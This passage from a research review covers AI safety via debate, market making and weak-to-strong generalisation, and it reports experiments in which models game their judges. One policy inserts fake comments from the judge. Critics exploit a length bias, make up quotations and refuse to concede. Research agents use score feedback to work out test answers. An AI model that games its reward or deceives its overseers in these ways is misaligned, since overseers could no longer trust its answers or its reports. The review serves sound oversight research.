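judgements. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 95% reliability, this is 58. The count includes judgements that Bob predicts for himself, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge checks very little because Bob has checked everything.

The lower bound supports much of what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, that debate works for robust arguments and has trouble with fragile ones. Mathematical proofs are extremely fragile, because one false step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. But some questions fit neither category. For example, whether a new reactor design is safe depends partly on uncertain evidence, yet a single mistake could still make the answer wrong.

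### Debaters have to learn what convinces the judge

These results describe how debaters should play once they know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how debaters would learn this. In its model, the debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they have. After each debate they see the verdict, but never the correct answer.

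Rewarding debaters for winning may not be enough. If the proposer makes a true claim and argues for it perfectly, the opponent loses whatever it says. An opponent that cares only about its worst-case record therefore has no reason to prefer one strategy to another, and might as well help the proposer win. In one example, such an opponent leaves the proposer wrong on at least a quarter of questions on average, however long training continues. If the opponent instead tries to minimise its losses in debates it could have won, the expected total number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

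Lechner and colleagues also found a case in which opposing debaters can get half of the questions wrong even with this better objective, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. On most questions in this example, the proposer has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept, so it can't guarantee losing fewer than half of its debates on average. There is also one question whose answer the debaters don't know until the judge's first verdict reveals it. A proposer that ignored the verdict and kept guessing would still lose only half the time, which is the best it can guarantee. Cooperating debaters aim to get answers right, so they remember the verdict. An opposing proposer could remember it too without hurting its record, so opposition makes this failure possible but not inevitable.

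Market making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, uses one arguer instead of two. One model predicts how confident a person will be in a claim after hearing the arguments, like the price in a betting market. A second model is rewarded for saying whatever changes this prediction most. If it raises the prediction from 50% to 80% with a misleading argument, it can earn a further reward by explaining why the argument is misleading and bringing the prediction back down, so training encourages it to argue against itself. Ideally, training ends when nothing it could say would change the prediction. An obfuscated argument could still leave the prediction wrong, because a model that can't find the flaw can't point it out.

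### When the judge is wrong

Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as correct by definition. Their own work on checking an AI's claims allows for human mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that real judgements are likely to be flawed, and left open whether their results could hold if the judge is wrong about some questions.

Even rare human errors could matter. In the example with three levels, Bob might catch a lying Alice in only one debate out of 64, so the judge needs 191 debates to be fairly sure of catching her. If people wrongly reject a true claim 1% of the time, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of those debates. Allowing her a few losses would help if the errors were random, but not if people were consistently wrong about some kind of claim, because a dishonest Alice could build her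 argument from such claims.

Wrong verdicts also interfere with learning. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most $d$ mistakes while learning from a judge who is always right. Lechner and colleagues proved that with $k$ wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to $kd$, and they found a strategy for the debaters that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a learner can keep the mistakes caused by $k$ wrong labels to about $k$, plus a number that grows more slowly.

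The raters Wen and colleagues recruited to judge AI answers and programs were wrong in 31% to 59% of cases. They had no debate to help them, and a debate should leave the judge with a much easier question. But the guarantee in the three-level example is useful only if people get that question wrong well under 1% of the time.

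## What has happened when debate was tried?

Most experiments on debate have measured only whether reading a debate makes a judge right more often. Training AIs on the judge's verdicts, as the 2018 proposal intended, costs more and gives the AIs a reason to look for the judge's weaknesses. Only a few teams have tried such training, most of them in 2026.

### Debates about things the judge can't see

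Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, as Quanta Magazine recounts, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. Two players saw the whole picture, claimed that it showed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player could choose misleading ones. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the players chose them.

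People arguing in words can mislead a judge in many more ways. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested whether debates of one or two turns helped people answer hard questions about long passages, and found no significant improvement in accuracy.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters had read a short story that the judge had not. The judge could question them after each turn, and they could show the judge quotations that the software verified. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says the team hired half of New York University's debate team to argue. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for an answer that is wrong half the time.

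Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. AI judges who couldn't see the story answered 76% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without help. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which fits the claim that the truth is easier to argue for.

Much of the gain in these two studies comes from hiding the text from the judge. A judge who hasn't read a story can only guess what a character did, and one genuine quotation may answer the question without any difficult reasoning. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. An AI working on a problem beyond human ability might have no hidden documents to quote, only reasoning that people struggle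 to follow.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation by having weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, without hiding any information from the judges. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, though by a smaller margin, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Beating consultancy is also a low bar, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of what any adviser argues, true or false. If the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time, so adding almost any opposing adviser would help. If the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge is right 74% of the time. The judge is no better at spotting lies in the second case, so accuracy alone can't measure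 how well a method would train an AI to be honest.

They propose measuring how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth:

$$\ln p_{\text{true}}-\ln p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29, and training would favour honesty. In a small test on 100 grade-school math problems, debate gave the truth the largest advantage, while consultancy gave it a smaller advantage than letting the judge answer without help.

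### When the critic knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argued for the same answer without a critic, so neither method forced a model to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

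The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
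| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate helped in three pairings of a critic and a judge. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might supply an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. These judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. The share of problems a judge could solve doesn't predict where debate helped.

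In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judges also checked far less once a critic joined, and summarised its disagreement as if it were testimony. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which one matters more. A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of judge capability. With so few pairings, that description fits the results about as well.

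Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A judge who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as one who read the whole debate. This means debates can be shorter, but also that the benefit came from a single independent critique rather than the long exchanges that the complexity results rely on.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate using claims they wrote about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of their 507 participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing claims, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

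The share of people choosing the right claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models didn't change significantly.

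Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. When one side used tricks such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the tricks changed at least one AI judge's mind, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. However, training a debater to win would also select for tricks that work.

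### When the debaters pull further ahead

A judge who can follow today's debaters may not be able to follow much stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast oversight gets worse as this gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated $g$ points below an opponent wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{g/400}}$$

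so a player who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. They gave each model one rating as a judge of debates and another as a debater, and compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena.

Encouragingly, stronger models were better judges but not noticeably better debaters. But when the researchers extended the trends to a 400-point gap in general ability between judge and debater, they estimated that oversight by debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time, even with intermediate models as stepping stones.

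The estimates for three other oversight games, including one in which a model looks for hidden backdoors in code, were between 9% and 14%. A judge who flips a coin picks the right side of a debate half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher estimate of 51.7% still means that the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. That estimate comes from straight lines fitted to models from early 2025 or before, so the size of the gap at which debate stops working is much less certain than the direction of the trend.

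### Training models to debate

Anthropic's early work on training debaters, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did improve a judge's accuracy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by training models to debate copies of themselves about stories hidden from the judge. They told each debater which answer to defend, so the models could learn to argue better but had no reason to choose a better answer.

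In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate achieves its goal of training a model to give better answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both roles, writing a solution as Alice and a critique of that solution as Bob.

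The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. It read the solution and the critique and decided whether Alice's final answer was right. It judged each debate eight times, so if six verdicts favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The policy started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

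The researchers also trained the policy with the same judge but no Bob, and separately with a verifiable reward that compared Alice's answer with the correct one. In the runs with a judge, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

With the judge alone, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though the reward kept rising. With debate, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. With the verifiable reward, accuracy reached 77.3%.

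One way to express this result is the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a baseline and the best attainable result that a method closes. The baseline here is the judge alone, and the verifiable reward stands in for the best attainable result. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

This percentage is quite uncertain because the whole gap is less than five points. If debate scored 73.7%, the bottom of the study's 95% interval, it would recover only 23% of the gap. The upper end of the gap also comes from a single training run.

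But debate may help more in practice than the 45% implies. The calculation compares each method at its peak accuracy, which a developer can't identify without the correct answers. Without those answers, a developer using the judge alone would see the reward rising and probably keep training while the answers got worse.

### How debate kept the judge useful

Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for verdicts no better than chance:

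$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge approves $a$ of the right answers and rejects $b$, and approves $c$ of the wrong answers and rejects $d$.

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.52. Now suppose Alice learns to sound more convincing without getting any more answers right, so the judge approves all 70 right answers and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.97, but the coefficient falls to 0.27 because the judge now approves nearly everything.

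When Alice faced the judge alone, the coefficient fell steadily as Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, Alice was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob in the game, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice didn't develop the same tricks. Bob pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and the judge worked through them. Two simpler remedies, having the judge choose the better of two solutions and making Alice write in short numbered steps, did worse than the judge alone.

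The tricks that fooled the judge also worked on new problems. When the researchers used a verifiable reward, the policy did considerably better on its training problems than on unseen ones, but the gap was much smaller when they used a judge. They suggest that a judge's weakness is the same across problems, so a trick that exploits it carries over more easily than mathematical skill does.

### The critic can cheat too

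Bob speaks after Alice, so he can tailor his critique to what she wrote. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, her reward no longer favours better answers. Accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper.

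The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Bob could still think at any length in private. All three limits kept training stable, but a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

Even with the limits, Bob was not always honest. One version of the prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, which Bob often followed early in training. But Bob got no reward for conceding, and late in training it rarely conceded under any version of the prompt. Bob also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to insist that Alice had made a catastrophic error.

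Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this matters less than it might seem, because developers would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who has to make the strongest case regardless of the truth. They still consider Bob's behaviour one of the method's main drawbacks, since it suggests the judge is easy to fool.

A further experiment supports that worry. The researchers trained Bob on Alice's solutions using the correct answers. Bob became good at classifying the solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for that, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

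### Weaker judges and longer debates

To widen the gap between judge and policy, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, Alice fooled this weakened judge sooner than the normal one. A critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more. With the reply, training with the weakened judge produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone.

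The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge. This may explain why Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, although they studied only judging and say rebuttals might still help in training.

In debates before the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice responded with accusations and capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after reading Alice's reply. This is some evidence that one debater's exaggerations can offset the other's, but a judge who gets the right result from two misleading arguments may not keep doing so as the debaters improve.

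### Other attempts at training

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems and had more trouble with the critic. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In four-turn debates, the critic sometimes called a solution correct at first and attacked it only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

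The proposer's accuracy rose anyway. This is possible because training compares attempts at the same problem. A judge that accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones is unreliable, but right answers still get more reward on average.

Kenton and colleagues think their results differ from those of Wells and colleagues partly because of the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of them and judge most of the solutions, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to report. The length limits on Bob probably matter too, since Kenton and colleagues expect a critic to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

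Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment questioned whether the critic needs training. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. The researchers imitated training by having the proposer or the critic pick the best of these samples, and they could strengthen either one separately by giving it more samples to choose from. The method cost about $500 per problem, so the main results cover only 28 problems in programming, logic and Lean proofs.

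On programming and Lean problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest led to overfitting when there was no critic, and adding a critic reduced it. Making the critic stronger had no measurable effect on the proposer's accuracy. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming and logic problems but hurt on Lean problems.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that the policy did no better with a fixed critic than with the judge alone, and they concluded that Alice and Bob must learn together. The two findings may be compatible. Gould and colleagues chose the best samples separately for each problem, so they couldn't reproduce a trick that a policy learns on one problem and uses on all the others. A fixed critic might be good enough until Alice has learned what it misses. Gould and colleagues also say that their sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger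 critic.

The more elaborate protocols have had little testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. They designed the rewards to follow the theory's assumptions, but found that the incentives in practice did not match those in the theory.

### What mathematics can show about other problems

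These training experiments used problems with known answers, although debate would be most useful where nobody knows the answers. Known answers let researchers see when a policy is fooling its judge, which they couldn't tell from the reward alone. Such problems are also a useful early test. Gould and colleagues argue that if debate can't improve a policy on them, it almost certainly won't on problems that are harder to verify.

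Success is less informative than failure would be, because the test was easier for the judge than judging work beyond human ability. A wrong answer to a competition problem usually comes from a specific mistake that a critic can point to in a few sentences. The quality of a city plan depends partly on values and predictions, and a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments about these from merely persuasive ones. DeepMind's judge could also solve two thirds of the problems without help, unlike a person judging work beyond human ability. The judge and the policy came from the same family of models, so they probably reason more alike than a person and a superhuman AI would.

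In the mathematics debates, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was sound. Her answer could still be correct even if Bob exposed a flaw in her reasoning, so the judge sometimes had to solve the problem to find out. Asking the judge only to confirm the flaw would have made the task easier and closer to the theory of debate.

The experiments also didn't test obfuscated arguments. A solution to a competition problem is short enough for a critic to read every step, and the debates ended after two or three turns. We can learn little from them about how debate would handle a false argument with a thousand plausible steps.

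Known answers also helped the researchers design the game. Seeing accuracy collapse helped them discover that long critiques ruined training. Without known answers, a developer would see only that Bob was winning nearly every debate, which could mean that Bob was fooling the judge or that Alice's work was bad.

For such problems, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models and treating a much stronger model's judgments as the correct answers. This would let researchers study debate about writing or open-ended research, but only on questions where they already have reason to trust the stronger model.

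## Does training on problems people can check carry over to those they cannot?

Debate and AI-assisted judging aim to help people judge answers to hard problems more accurately. Another approach trains the model on flawed verdicts, or only on verdicts for easier problems, and relies on it to generalise. This could work if a strong model has already learned what makes a proof valid or a program safe. People would then only have to indicate which of the model's concepts they mean, and flawed or easy examples may be enough for that.

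### A weak model teaches a strong one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this question at OpenAI by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct answers to half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers instead. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the initial training of the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as that of the smallest.

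If the student learned its labels perfectly, it would copy every mistake. In almost every case it did better than its teacher, which the researchers called weak-to-strong generalisation. One of their smaller experiments used pictures. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. A stronger model was right 64.2% of the time when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. With the weak supervisor as the baseline, the performance gap recovered was

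$$\frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6}=\frac{7.6}{18.3}\approx 41.5\%$$

The main experiments covered three kinds of task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. They did worst at reward modelling on people's comparisons of ChatGPT answers, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Since reward modelling is the task developers would most need this for, Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

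They improved the language results by encouraging the student to trust itself. Let $w$ be the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", and let $\hat s$ be the student's own current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". This method, called a confidence loss, trains the student towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,\hat s$$

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 but the student's own prediction is "no". With $\alpha=0$, the target probability for "yes" is 0.7, so training pushes the student towards "yes". With $\alpha=0.75$, the value used for the largest students, the target is $0.25\times0.7=0.175$, so the student learns to keep predicting "no". The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises early in training, so the student first learns from the labels what the task is.

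With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It sometimes hurt performance when the models were close in size. The method also sets the cut-off for rounding so that half of the student's answers count as "yes", which was right for these balanced datasets but would be a guess on a new problem. No method worked on every task, and in chess, passing labels up through a chain of intermediate models worked better.

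### Which mistakes the student copies

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 solutions as right or wrong and mislabels 300 of them. If the mistakes are random, no rule predicts them, so a student model does best by learning the rule behind the other 700 labels, and it can end up right nearly every time. If instead all 300 mistakes are long, wrong solutions that the supervisor approved, the rule "approve it if it is correct or long" fits all 1,000 labels. A student that learns this rule is wrong as often as the supervisor.

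Burns and colleagues confirmed this with artificial labels. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels. When the supervisor used only some of the information available to the student, so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, the student barely improved on the supervisor. With real models as supervisors, larger students copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, perhaps because one model's errors are hard for another to fit.

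Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then declined as they trained longer and learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for stopping early and finds that the supervisor's quality limits the student.

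Too many labels can have the same effect as too much training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. The teacher and student are the same kind of model, trained in the same way. If the teacher's rule has 1,000 weights, its labels for 1,000 new inputs generally determine every weight, and the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer labels, the student can't fully reproduce the teacher, and what it loses may be mostly noise. With too few, it also loses what the teacher got right. The student therefore outperforms the teacher only at intermediate numbers of labels, and in some conditions there are two separate ranges where it does so. The paper also cites experiments with language models in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually removed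 the benefit.

The student's starting point also matters. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) represent a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space. They proved that for a hard concept, a student that starts in a random direction learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. If initial training has already brought the student close enough to the right direction, training on flawed labels brings it closer, until the supervisor's bias prevents further improvement. The proof guarantees this only for students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, depending on the type of model, but in simulations students improved from up to about 50 degrees away. The researchers then tested hundreds of copies of Pythia and OLMo language models saved at different stages of initial training. Students from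 early stages failed to outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in training. This supports the idea that weak labels bring out something the model has already learned.

The most accurate supervisor is not always the best teacher, because the student does not learn all of the supervisor's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student does better when it cannot represent, and so cannot learn, the larger part of the supervisors' error.

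### Learning which labels to trust

A developer can also remove doubtful labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the weak teacher's internal activity, whether the teacher's answer was right. They then trained the student only on the answers this network rated most likely to be right. The table compares this with training on equal numbers of either correct answers or teacher's answers chosen without regard to the ratings. The last column uses the weak teacher as the baseline.

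| Task (teacher → student) | Teacher | Untrained student | Unfiltered answers | Trusted answers | Correct answers | Gap recovered, unfiltered → trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (Qwen3-0.6B → 14B) | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 97% → 100% |
| Competition mathematics (Qwen3-1.7B → 8B) | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% | 94% → 97% |
| Chess puzzles (Qwen3-0.6B → 14B) | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 95% → 113% |
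| Chess puzzles (OLMo2-1B → 13B) | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 38% → 50% |

The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look because the untrained students were already far better than their teachers. This alone accounts for 78% of the gap in general knowledge and 63% in mathematics, and filtering added about a point or less. In chess, every untrained student scored zero under the test's rules, so part of what the students learned may have been how to give an answer in the required form.

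Filtering did make a clear difference in chess. The Qwen teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but 95% of its trusted answers were correct. The student trained on those answers beat the one trained on correct answers to randomly chosen puzzles. Replacing the few wrong trusted answers with the official ones changed the student's score only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The researchers then used each student as the teacher of the next larger one, and the final student reached 48.2%.

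AI agents have found methods that work even on preferences between chatbot answers, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues did worst. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, run in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, recovered 97%. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code. But another of their top methods, tested on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, raised the score by only half a point, which could be due to chance.

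The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on the correct answers. Some used the scores to work out the answers to the test questions they were least sure of. As in the debate experiments, the search for a good method depended on known answers.

Training a trust function also requires correct answers, though not to the problems the student trains on. For competition mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on an easier set of problems. It carried over to harder problems of the same form but worked less well when moved to a different kind of task, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Using it on problems beyond human ability would mean assuming that the signs of a right answer are the same for those problems.

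### From easy problems to hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalisation relies on a similar assumption about the student itself. People train it only on problems they can label correctly, then use it on harder ones. This avoids teaching it mistakes, but its training no longer resembles the work it will do.

Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They trained models only on puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300. The models improved on puzzles rated up to about 1500 and often higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than before the puzzle training, or slightly worse. The models had already been trained on many games between players rated at least 1800, so they had probably learned some stronger play that training on easy puzzles did not bring out.

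The language tasks gave better results. The researchers rated each question by the size of the smallest model that could reliably answer it. Large models trained only on easy questions often did well on hard ones, although training on harder questions generally helped, even when the number of questions was the same and every label was correct. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, and students trained on the easiest 30% did very well on the hard ones. But GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, including some that small models found easy, so part of that success may come from a poor measure of difficulty.

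### Labels that fit together

If the model already has the right concept, perhaps it can label the examples itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a way to do this without any human labels. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable and that don't contradict one another, then trains the model on them. The score for a set of labels is

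$$\alpha\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})\;-\;I$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $P$ is the probability that the model gives to that label, $I$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

One of their illustrations uses four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Marking honesty and correct code as more harmless follows a single idea, so the model can guess each label from the other three. If it gives each label a probability of 0.9, the sum of the log probabilities is $4\ln0.9=-0.42$. Marking honesty and cheating as more harmless follows no obvious idea, and if each probability falls to 0.5, the sum is $-2.77$. The method also counts contradictions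 because calling every statement true would make the labels easy to predict too.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck.

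On grade-school mathematics, a model trained on these labels judged 77.0% of solutions correctly, compared with 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The test most relevant to problems beyond human ability was guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. People were right 60% of the time, and the model was right 79.7% of the time without any labels.

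The researchers also used the method to train a reward model, and then a version of Claude Sonnet 4, without human preference labels. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model scored the two assistants, so the comparison can show how well the new one meets an existing standard but not whether it exceeds that standard.

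*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that this works because the method searches for the simplest set of answers, and the model's initial training determines what counts as simple. This also explains a failure that Wen, Ankner and colleagues set up on purpose. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

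A concept that is simpler or more prominent than the truth can mislead the search in the same way. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets with such distractions for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). In one, they paired a right and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem and altered one of the two, chosen at random, for instance by adding exclamation marks or having a character in the prompt agree with it. The most prominent distractions reduced performance the most. In another dataset, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were true, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

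They also tried training sets in which nearly every example was correct, as would happen when looking for rare malicious code, and sets that mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no right answer. No method reliably overcame any of these problems. The methods tested included one related to the label search that needs less computation, and a truth detector trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. Combining several methods helped only partly.

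### When everyone makes the same mistake

The supervisors in these experiments were mostly small language models, whose mistakes a larger model is unlikely to have learned to predict. People's mistakes about problems beyond their ability may be much easier to learn, because many people may share them and a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing is good at predicting what people will say. Predicting people's answers would then match human labels better than answering correctly, because the labels are wrong wherever people are wrong.

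In an extreme version of this test, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor's labels by repeating the opinion. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. A superhuman model that could accurately predict people's opinions would have almost the same shortcut, even though those opinions wouldn't be in its prompt.

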